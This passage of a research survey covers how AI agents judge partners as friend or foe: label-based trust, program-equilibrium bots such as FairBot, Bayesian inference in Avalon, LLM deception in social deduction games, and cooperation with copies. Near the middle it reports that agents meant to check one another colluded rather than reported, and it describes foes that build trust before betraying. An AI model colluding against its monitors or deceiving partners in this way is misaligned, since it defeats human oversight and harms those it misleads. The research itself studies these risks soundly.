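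The agents' restraint toward humans thus depended on recognising them as human, and a false rejection (here, taking a human for a simulation) removed that restraint. This is a reason to protect the information that agents use to identify humans. It doesn't show that agents are hostile to people they recognise as people, and no real people took part. The agents also gave up nothing by making their allocations. When Chen let GPT-4o mini agents keep points, the effect of a bare label fell from 2.7 to 1.5.

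Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a similar exception for humans when agents decide whom to believe. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with responses from seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often each model switched from its own answer to the wrong one.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Models that adopted it |
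|---|---|
| Participants without labels | 13.3% |
| Own group, average of three kinds of group | 16.7% |
| Other group, average of three kinds of group | 7.6% |
| Other group, arbitrary colour | 4.2% |
| Humans | 11.8% |

The models discounted agents with another colour far more than they discounted humans. The result for humans did not differ significantly from that for unlabelled participants. Soffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because models are trained to defer to people, or because they already assume that unlabelled participants are human.

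These models were responding to the group label rather than checking the answer, even when they ignored a group that happened to be wrong. When a single outsider gave the correct answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, the model adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, more often than without the outsider. Asking the models to reason before answering made them less likely to follow a wrong majority, with a rate of 6.7% for unlabelled participants, and removed most of the difference between groups.

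### Choosing which labels agents see

A label helps when agents need the information it carries and nobody gains by faking it. The two GPT-3.5 models that blocked an ambulance would have benefited from labels showing which country's driving rules each had learned. Either could then have adapted to the other, and a false label would only have delayed the ambulance that both were trying to let through.

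If agents gain by exploiting trust, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, some will copy a plain label to appear trustworthy. Agents then need evidence besides the label that is harder to copy, such as a record of the individual's behaviour. Distrust between groups can also be reasonable in these settings. If two companies' agents compete for the same contract, company names help each agent identify whose interests the other serves.

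A model's family had no such relevance in the voting games. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that agents see only the skills relevant to the task, while the software that coordinates them keeps a record of which model each agent uses. The software could use this record when family matters, for example to choose a reviewer from a different family, which is less likely to make the same mistakes.

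To check whether a label is dividing the agents, developers can shuffle it among them, as these researchers did. Agents that keep trusting the same partners after the shuffle are probably responding to behaviour. If their trust moves with the label instead, agents that have done nothing wrong will lose partners because of their labels.

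## Programs that read each other's source code

An agent that could read another agent's source code might not need a group label, because the code, unlike the label, determines what the other agent does.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player, such as a person or a company, submits a program to act on its behalf. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same.

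### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the two texts. If they are identical it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

Suppose both players submit this program, with the same payoffs as before. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. The player who switched gets at most 1, and so loses at least 2 by switching.

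In the ordinary single-round game, defecting is the better choice because it has no effect on what the partner does. Here, changing one program also changes the other program's action. Mimics ruined the secret handshake by sending the signal and then defecting, but a program can't have exactly the same text as another and follow different rules.

Now suppose one player accidentally types an extra space. The program works as before, but the texts no longer match, so each program falsely rejects a friend by defecting, and each player gets 1. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave another example in a podcast interview, Filan's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the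 same thing, but the programs defect against each other.

If programs compare source code less strictly, foes can again copy what the programs look for. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs just looked for particular words in their opponent's code. As he remembered it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

Players can avoid false rejections by agreeing on a text beforehand, but this is hard if they write their programs separately. They could also give each program a list of acceptable partners, though someone would have to work out in advance which programs belonged on it. (Programs can also cooperate on the basis of partial similarity, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proposes.)

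### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a program that could work out for itself whether to cooperate. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers, so facts about what a program will do can be proved from these axioms.

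FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since it easily finds a proof that the program will cooperate, and defects against one that always defects, since no such proof exists. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and whether the other will depends on what it can prove about the first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule.

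Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles the question. For any statement P, if the axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they can also prove P itself. Consistent axioms can't prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P, so the theorem doesn't make every statement provable. Proving it for a false P such as 0 = 1 would amount to proving that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

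The argument for two FairBots then goes as follows.

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose P is provable. Then it is also provable that each FairBot cooperates.
3. FairBot cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent will. Both therefore cooperate, so P is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 use only facts about how the programs work, so the axioms can prove their conclusion, "if P is provable, then P is true".
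5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove P.
6. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

This argument doesn't require the two programs to have identical source code, so FairBots still cooperate when their code differs by an extra space or is written in different programming languages.

The outcome does depend on what the program tries to prove. A reversed FairBot, for example, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The same six steps, with defection in place of cooperation, show that two of these programs defect against each other.

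*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets its reversed version. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in the paper's proof system gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs are mirror images under this swap, so they must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the reversed version cooperates.

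A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and two such FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified this result in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

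### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 3 against a program that always cooperates, though it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to earn the 5. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against an unconditional cooperator, which fails the second test, and cooperates with FairBot, which passes both.

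For the second test, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates.

The table shows what each program on the left earns against each opponent.

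| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Exact-copy program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy program** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five opponents, but it does so by exploiting altruists, which get 0 when they show it their code.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with the example of a cold virus. A person with a cold could "cooperate" with the virus by going out and infecting friends, and the virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. The virus will behave the same way whatever the person does, so the person has no reason to spread it. Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting an unconditional cooperator is wise when another strategist wrote it. That strategist might have chosen at random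 between an unconditional cooperator and a program that checks how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators.

No program can be best against every opponent, because someone can always write one that punishes a particular program and rewards all others.

### Simulating the opponent

A more direct way to predict a program is to run it. But if two programs each run the other, every simulated program starts another simulation, and neither program ever decides.

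*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) presents a simple solution. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. This resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last. The probability of continuing past *n* levels is (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows. With ε = 0.1, this probability is 35% after 10 levels and 0.5% after 50, and the simulation runs for 10 levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates, the program above it copies that move, and so on up to the two programs that are really playing, so both always cooperate.

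A program that always defects gets 5 against this program with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4ε on average. This is less than the 3 from cooperating if ε is below 1/2. But a program that defects only occasionally can do better than one that always defects, because most simulations of it will show it cooperating. With these payoffs, no deviation raises a player's average payoff if ε is 1/3 or less.

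*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, despite being different types of program. The simulating program occasionally cooperates with a defector, so mutual cooperation extends to PrudentBot only if PrudentBot accepts opponents that defect against defectors with high probability rather than with certainty. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of these three.

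Simulation gets harder with more players. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. If ε is below 1/2, the average number of simulations grows at each level and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) makes the process end with probability 1 by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how many levels they will run. In the basic version, however, the average running time is still infinite for small ε.

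### Neural networks, substitutions and computing costs

These results assume that programs can learn something useful from each other's code. A company could publish the code that runs its language model, but that code mostly multiplies large tables of numbers and may be the same for an honest agent and a dishonest one. The difference lies in the model's instructions and its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights whether a model will cooperate.

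An exact-copy program could compare two sets of weights, but it would reject a model that had received even slight further training. Matching weights also wouldn't be enough to show that two agents share goals, since one instance of a model can work for a buyer and another for a seller. If the comparison also included the agents' instructions, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would never match.

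FairBot would do no better. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. They prefer simulation because a program can run a network without having to analyse it. However, the simulation has to include whatever instructions, memory and messages the agent will have when it makes the real decision. An agent that could tell the two apart could also cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

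Reading a player's code helps only if the player runs that code. Suppose a player shows FairBot's code but secretly runs a program that always defects. An opponent that trusts the displayed code cooperates, and the cheating player gets a payoff of 5. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action, the stable outcomes (when players don't randomise over programs) are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

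The assurance doesn't have to be perfect. If an opponent misses a substitution with probability *u* and defects whenever it notices one, the cheater gets 1 + 4*u* on average. Cheating is then better than cooperating only if *u* is above 1/2. The threshold is lower when the gain from cheating is larger, so an agent handling large payments would need better evidence, such as a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced its answer.

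Proof-based programs also need a lot of computing power. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their programs might require impossibly long computations. Duclaux and colleagues call the proof search impractical to run, so they proved how the programs would behave without running them. Their Lean files contain about 159,000 lines, mostly written by agents built on Claude models.

They also found cases that their methods can't decide. For example, an opponent may cooperate only because its own search fails. To predict this, a program has to prove that the search fails, and the proof may be longer than any the program can consider.

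Proof search may still be a useful simplified model of agents that have good reasons, but not proof, for their predictions of each other's behaviour. In the interview, both Filan and Oesterheld favoured this reading, but Filan cautioned that Löb's theorem may not apply to looser kinds of evidence.

### Language models as programmers

One way around unreadable weights is to have a language model write a short program and let the program make the decisions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models could read and write such programs.

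The reading test used 239 strategies that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models were given each program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names that might give the answer away, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with random strings. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

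Newer models may well do better, but the test is easier than the problem FairBot faces. An unconditional cooperator doesn't react to its opponent, so the model never had to predict two programs that were predicting each other.

In the writing test, instances of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, submitted Python programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs, for ten cycles in all. Some agents had to maximize their own payoff. Others had to do this without deception or exploitation, and a third group could use deception where it helped.

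The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead the opponent. Even so, they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost some payoff to the other two kinds, but they mostly wrote defences against exploitation and limited their losses.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first cycle. Later programs mainly responded to the opponent's previous moves, and many were variants of tit for tat. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without access to code, so these results are weak evidence that transparency itself helped.

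Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the starting mix determined whether the cooperative or the deceptive agents took over. In a game where two players collect coloured coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain payoff maximizers always won, and the cooperative objective disappeared even though all the agents could read each other's code.

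### Threats, secrets and collusion

The exact-copy program carries a threat to defect, and players can use similar threats to enforce an unfair deal. Suppose Alice's program cooperates 60% of the time if Bob's program always cooperates, and always defects if Bob submits anything else. Under this deal, Alice averages 3.8 and Bob averages 1.8. Bob gets at most 1 if he refuses, so he does better by accepting. Alice could cooperate just over a third of the time and average almost 4.33, and Bob would still do better by accepting.

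Tennenholtz proved that programs can make stable any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it could secure if all the others tried to hurt that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this minimum payoff is 1. In games with more than two players, all the other programs can punish one that deviates.

Transparency doesn't determine which of these deals the players will reach. If Alice and Bob each submit a program that accepts only the 60% deal in its owner's favour, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Readable code makes both threats credible, but the players have already submitted their programs and can't back down.

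Players whose interests are opposed may prefer to keep their code secret. Oesterheld notes that trading firms don't want competitors to know how their software works. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises a program to beat a fixed opponent, and in some trials it can read the opponent's code. The opponent can't read the model's program, so it can't make its cooperation depend on what the model writes.

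Mutual transparency can also help agents cooperate against everyone else. If the two petrol stations published their pricing programs, each could program its prices to stay high only while the other's code did the same. They could do this without making a secret agreement or waiting to see each other's prices.

Duclaux and colleagues study this risk in safety schemes where AI agents are supposed to check one another. They model it as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means colluding and defecting means reporting the other agent. In simulations with eight programs, including a version of FairBot, that could read each other's code, every population they sampled ended up colluding completely. When they varied how much the programs could learn about each other, more information generally led to more collusion. They suggest that designers should control how much the agents can learn about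 one another.

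## Inferring friend or foe from behaviour

An agent that can't read its partner's code can still watch what the partner does. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) describes a learning agent with two ways to plan, one for friends and one for foes.

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. With a partner present, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>) for every pair of actions, where s is the situation, a<sub>1</sub> is its own action and a<sub>2</sub> is its partner's. After each step, it moves the estimate toward

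R + γV(s′)

Here R is the reward it just received, V(s′) is the value of the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. The two labels lead to different ways of calculating V, which Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out for two players:

Friend: V(s) = max<sub>a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub></sub> Q(s, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>)

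Foe: V(s) = max<sub>P<sub>1</sub></sub> min<sub>a<sub>2</sub></sub> Σ<sub>a<sub>1</sub></sub> P<sub>1</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>) Q(s, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>)

With a friend, the learner assumes that both agents will choose the actions that are best for the learner. With a foe, it assumes that the other agent will minimise the learner's payoff, so it chooses the probabilities P<sub>1</sub> for its own actions that maximise its worst-case expected payoff.

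In the stag hunt, the friend rule gives a value of 4 and the foe rule gives 2. A learner that mistakes a foe for a friend joins the hunt alone and gets 0 instead of 2, while one that mistakes a friend for a foe stays out and gets 2 instead of 4. The second mistake is harder to notice because the learner receives the reward it expected.

A wrong label also distorts earlier decisions. Suppose the learner must first choose between a certain reward of 3 and going to the hunt. If it wrongly labels its partner a friend, it goes to the hunt and gets 0 when the partner stays out. If it wrongly labels its partner a foe, it takes the 3 even though the partner is willing to hunt.

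Littman's algorithm needs someone to label the other agents as friends or foes, and the payoffs don't always determine which label is right. Shoham and colleagues explain that the friend rule suits games with an outcome that is best for every agent at once. The foe rule suits games with a saddle point, where no agent gains by changing its own action and none loses if the other changes. The stag hunt has both: everyone joining the hunt is best for all, and everyone staying out is a saddle point.

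The Prisoner's Dilemma has no outcome that is best for both agents. A learner that applied the friend rule anyway would value the game at 5, because it would expect its partner to cooperate while it defected.

Researchers have proved that the algorithm learns the correct values in suitable games, but the proofs require its estimates to keep the right structure throughout learning. Shoham and colleagues consider this condition extremely unlikely to hold and hard to check in advance.

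### Reactions to a private strategy

*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) replaces the labels "friend" and "foe" with a continuous scale. It examines how an environment, which may include other agents, reacts to an agent's private strategy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. The environment might have learned these probabilities from past experience or spying. A friendly environment uses them to raise the agent's payoff, an adversarial one uses them to lower it, and an indifferent one ignores them.

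The model has a single objective function:

J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) D<sub>KL</sub>(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) D<sub>KL</sub>(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

X is the agent's action, Z is the environment's, and E[U(X, Z)] is the agent's average payoff. Q now stands for each side's default strategy, and P for the strategy it adopts after taking the other side into account. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far P departs from Q, and is zero if they are the same.

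The agent chooses P(X) to make J as large as possible. The size of α determines how freely it can depart from its default, and at α = 0 it can't depart at all. The size of β does the same for the environment, which maximizes J if β is positive and minimizes it if β is negative. When α and β are both very large in magnitude, a positive β gives Littman's friend rule and a negative β gives the foe rule.

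For a fixed agent strategy, the environment's best response is

P(z) = Q(z) e<sup>βU(z)</sup> / N

where U(z) is the agent's average payoff if the environment does z, and N makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Ortega and Legg demonstrated this with four simulated two-armed slot machines. In every round, the machine puts a reward behind one arm, by default the first arm 40% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent either flips a fair coin to choose an arm or pulls each arm 500 times in a fixed order. If the agent always pulls the first arm of the friendly machine, for example, the reward is there with probability 0.4*e* / (0.4*e* + 0.6), or 64%. The table shows the formula's average success rates.

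| Machine | β | Agent flips a coin | Agent follows a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 72% |
| Adversarial | −1 | 50% | 28% |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 50% | 13% |

Choosing by coin flip protects the agent from the adversarial machines, but it also keeps the agent from learning which machine is which. To find out, the agent has to act predictably, which a foe can exploit.

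In a second experiment, one arm had both the highest average payoff and the least variable payoff. A highly rational agent mostly chose this arm when the machine was indifferent and spread its choices across the arms when the machine was hostile. As the machine became friendlier, the agent switched to arms with lower average but more variable payoffs, because a friendly machine can shift variable payoffs upward more easily. An agent that underestimates how friendly the machine is therefore also loses reward.

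In the third experiment, an agent sorted points into two classes while the environment chose the correct labels. A strongly hostile environment flipped nearly all the labels of a fixed classifier. When the agent could react, it randomised its classifier slightly and did much better.

An agent can estimate β from experience with Bayes' rule. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be friendly (β = 1) or adversarial (β = −1). The agent commits to the first arm for ten pulls and finds a reward behind it six times. Each success is 3.27 times as likely with a friendly machine as with an adversarial one, and each failure is 0.44 times as likely. The odds that the machine is friendly are then about 47 to 1.

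This calculation assumes that the machine's attitude stays the same. Ortega and Legg acknowledge that learning from past interactions requires such an assumption, because their definition covers only a single round.

A low β also doesn't mean a partner is safe. A program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma reacts to nothing, so its β is 0, but cooperating with it is still a mistake. The agent has to learn the partner's default strategy as well as its reactions.

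### Hidden roles in Avalon

In the board game *The Resistance: Avalon*, players must work out who is on their side while some of the others try to mislead them. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, an agent built to play the five-player version.

Three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies, one of whom is the Assassin, know each other. One Resistance member, Merlin, also knows who the spies are. In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes publicly on the proposal. If a majority approves, the team members secretly choose whether the mission succeeds. Resistance members must choose success, but a single spy can make the mission fail. Players see how many team members chose failure, but not which ones.

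The Resistance wins after three successful missions, unless the Assassin then correctly guesses who Merlin is. The spies win after three failed missions, or if the players reject five proposals in a row.

There are ten possible pairs of spies and six ways to assign Merlin and the Assassin for each pair, so DeepRole starts with 60 equally likely assignments of roles. It updates their probabilities as follows:

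b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × C(h, ρ) × Π<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub>(h, ρ)

Here ρ is an assignment, h is the public history, and b(ρ) is the initial probability of ρ. C is 0 if the history makes ρ impossible and 1 otherwise. Each π<sub>i</sub> is the probability that player *i* would have acted as it did if ρ were true.

Suppose A and B go on a mission and it fails. At least one of them must be a spy, so DeepRole sets the probability of the 18 role assignments in which both are Resistance members to zero. If the remaining 42 are equally likely, the probability that A is a spy rises from 40% to 57%, and the probability that C, who stayed behind, is a spy falls to 29%.

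Votes add weaker evidence. Suppose spies approve a team that includes a spy 90% of the time, while Resistance members approve it 50% of the time. If C voted for the team, the probability that C is a spy goes back up to 42%.

DeepRole gets its versions of these percentages from its own planning. It repeatedly simulates the game from the current position and raises the probability of actions that would have turned out better, a method called counterfactual regret minimization. Neural networks estimate the value of positions too far ahead to simulate. DeepRole learned entirely by playing against itself, so its inferences about people depend on them playing somewhat as it would.

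Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole on a website where people play Avalon. The table compares how often DeepRole and a human each won as the fifth player.

| Other four players | Fifth player's side | DeepRole wins | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Either | 60.0% | 48.1% |
| Humans | Resistance | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| Humans | Spies | 67.4% | 59.7% |
| DeepRole | Either | 46.9% | 38.8% |
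| DeepRole | Resistance | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| DeepRole | Spies | 65.6% | 57.8% |

DeepRole did this without reading or writing any chat messages, which suggests that votes and missions alone reveal a lot. But it played only 80 games with four humans. Its overall advantage in those games, 12 percentage points, is about twice the standard error, and its advantages on each side are less certain. The results among four DeepRole agents come from thousands of games.

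When DeepRole played for the Resistance, it usually identified the spies quickly in games where three missions succeeded, but it had often formed wrong beliefs about who they were in games where three missions failed. So its mistakes mattered most when the spies were deceiving people successfully.

Friends may also have reasons to look like foes. In one recorded game, Merlin voted against teams without spies to avoid seeming too well informed, which exasperated a Resistance teammate. In another, a human Merlin kept proposing teams without spies. The missions succeeded, but DeepRole, playing the Assassin, recognised Merlin from these proposals and won.

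### Language models in hidden-role games

Language models can use what players say as evidence, but they may also accept it as true. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the reasoning involved. Two of five players are evil, and two missions fail, one with a team of Alice and Bob and the other with a team of Carol and Dave. Each team must have included one evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, must be good. Smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to work this out.

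Rahimirad and colleagues therefore built an agent, GRAIL, that tracks beliefs with a separate probability model, trained on records of more than 100,000 games. A language model reads the chat and labels each player as seeming more suspicious, less suspicious or the same as before. The probability model combines these labels with the votes and missions. GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if the probability model rates every member as more likely good than evil.

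In games against other agents, with four good players and two evil ones, GRAIL won 75% of the time as the good side, compared with 71% for the full DeepSeek-R1 and 40% for OpenAI's o4-mini. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did worse than the 70-billion-parameter version because it gave in to evil players who asked to join the team.

Three GRAIL agents and one person then played as the good side against two human opponents and won 10 of 15 games. With o4-mini agents in place of GRAIL, the good side won 4. The difference is large but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. GRAIL was less confident about who was evil than in games against language models, and Rahimirad and colleagues concluded that humans were better at deception than the models.

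*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) appears to find the opposite in Mafia, a game where a hidden minority tries to avoid being voted out. A language model that read the transcripts identified the mafia less accurately in 35 games between GPT-4o agents than in 28 games between people. The two results can both be right, because GRAIL relied heavily on votes and missions, whereas Kao's detector had to judge from the conversation. Language models may write convincing messages while their actions still reveal which side they are on.

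Newer models play against stronger opponents, which makes scores hard to compare across years. The 2026 paper *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, for example, used GPT-5.4 as the opponent in Avalon. It reports that an agent with a growing library of strategies won only about 1% less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also points out that the good side has the harder task because evil players know one another from the start.

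Training can improve a model's ability to spot foes. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first rewarded small open models only for winning. Results were erratic, since it is hard to tell from a win which message or vote helped. Rewarding correct guesses about roles worked better. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying players' teams in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%, improving most in later missions, when there was more evidence to combine.

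The same kind of training also improved deception. In a version of Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues trained models to draw votes away from a hidden werewolf. Training raised the win rate of DeepSeek-7B's side by 48 percentage points, though most other models improved much less.

Persuasion can also hurt the good side if its beliefs are wrong. Prompting Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence others, without asking it to infer their roles first, lowered its win rate in Werewolf from 21% to 12%. Using both instructions raised it to 34%.

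### Cues about a partner's goals

A partner may be unsuitable simply because it has different goals. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studied agents that have to decide whether to work with a partner or alone, with only noisy information about the partner's goals.

In one game, two agents move around a grid. Each corner is worth 1 to an agent that values it, but only if both agents go there. The centre is worth 0.2, which an agent can get alone. Neither agent can move again after reaching one of these squares. An agent should therefore head for a corner it values if its partner is more than 20% likely to join it, a much lower threshold than in the stag hunt.

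The agent sees a cue for each goal its partner might have. The cue is 1 if the partner has the goal and 0 if it doesn't, plus random noise. An agent that treats any cue above 0.5 as a 1 would be wrong about 1% of the time with the usual noise variance of 0.05, and about 31% of the time with a variance of 1.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues distinguish over-collaboration, where an agent pursues a joint goal that its partner doesn't share, from under-collaboration, where it misses a joint goal that the two could have achieved. These errors correspond to false acceptance and false rejection, although the partner here doesn't intend harm.

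The paper's method, GRILL, first learns how to pursue each goal by imitating other agents, then uses reinforcement learning to learn which goal to choose. In a harder fruit-collecting game, it chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time and earned more than three other methods. It almost never over-collaborated, but it missed slightly more chances to cooperate than the other methods. In the corner game, every method sometimes went to a corner when the partner shared none of its goals. A standard reinforcement learner chose correctly less than 30% of the time in that situation.

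Watching the partner's actions helped most when the cues were poor. A version of GRILL that also learned to predict its partner's actions earned 5.5% more in the fruit game with the usual noise, 95% more with a noise variance of 1, and 143% more without any cue.

The cues in these games are noisy, but no partner gains by faking them. A partner that did gain could fake a cue as easily as it could fake a badge.

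### Cooperation when little is at stake

Actions can mislead too. A foe with enough foresight may cooperate while betrayal would gain it little, and wait for a better opportunity.

Suppose two agents play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, then one round with every payoff 100 times as large. One agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects in every later round.

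| Partner's strategy | Partner's total payoff |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 360 |
| Defects from the start | 124 |
| Cooperates for 20 rounds, then defects | 560 |

A foe's most profitable strategy is to behave exactly like a friend for the first 20 rounds. If half of all partners are friends and the rest are foes who follow this strategy, the probability that a partner is a friend is still 50% after 20 rounds of cooperation. If foes instead defected at random in 20% of the small rounds, the same record would raise the probability to 99%. A good record is therefore stronger evidence of a friend when a foe would already have had a reason to behave badly. Reputation scores have the same weakness, since a foe can earn a good score in low-stakes interactions and exploit it in a high-stakes one.

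Raising the stakes gradually doesn't remove the incentive to wait. Suppose the usual payoffs are multiplied by *s* in the current round and by *s*′ in the next. A foe gets 5*s* and then *s*′ if it betrays its partner now, or 3*s* and then 5*s*′ if it waits a round. Waiting is better whenever *s*′ is more than half of *s*, so a foe that expects growing stakes will keep cooperating until the last round.

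An agent may also turn hostile without planning a betrayal. Its objective may give it little reason to fight until resources become scarce, as in the apple-picking game Gathering.

Training can produce a similar pattern by accident. Zhang and colleagues rewarded one model only for winning as Avalon's Assassin. It learned to give short, agreeable replies during missions and discussions and save its effort for identifying Merlin at the end. Its early replies had little effect on its reward, so they were poor evidence of what it would do when its choice mattered. There is no sign that it was agreeable in order to gain trust.

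Cooperation is better evidence when the partner gives up a substantial gain and has no larger one to wait for. An agent that hasn't seen such a case can limit its losses by capping how much it entrusts to a partner, however good the partner's record. In the example, the cooperating agent loses 300 in the final betrayal, the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and for being exploited. If it refused any round worth more than ten times the usual payoffs, it could lose at most 30 in a betrayal.

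## Language models paired with copies of themselves

An agent that meets a copy of itself can predict its partner's choice without having watched it play. If both copies receive the same prompt and neither chooses at random, they will make the same decision. An agent that recognises this may have a reason to cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The similarity threshold

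Suppose two agents play one round with the usual payoffs, and they make the same choice with probability *s*. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's expects 3*s* if it cooperates and *s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 − 4*s*, if it defects. Cooperating is better when 3*s* > 5 − 4*s*, which means *s* must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

With an exact copy, *s* is 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. When *s* is 1/2, the agent's choice carries no information about its partner's, and defecting yields 3 on average, compared with 1.5 for cooperating.

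Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, give the general threshold:

*s*\* = (T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, S for cooperating with a defector, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. The formula is meant to describe people. In the experiments, pairs of strangers met briefly and then played single-round games, and how similar the players felt to each other helped predict their choices.

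Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. An agent that follows the rival theory, causal decision theory, considers only the effects of its choice. Its choice has no effect on its partner's, so it defects even against a perfect copy of itself.

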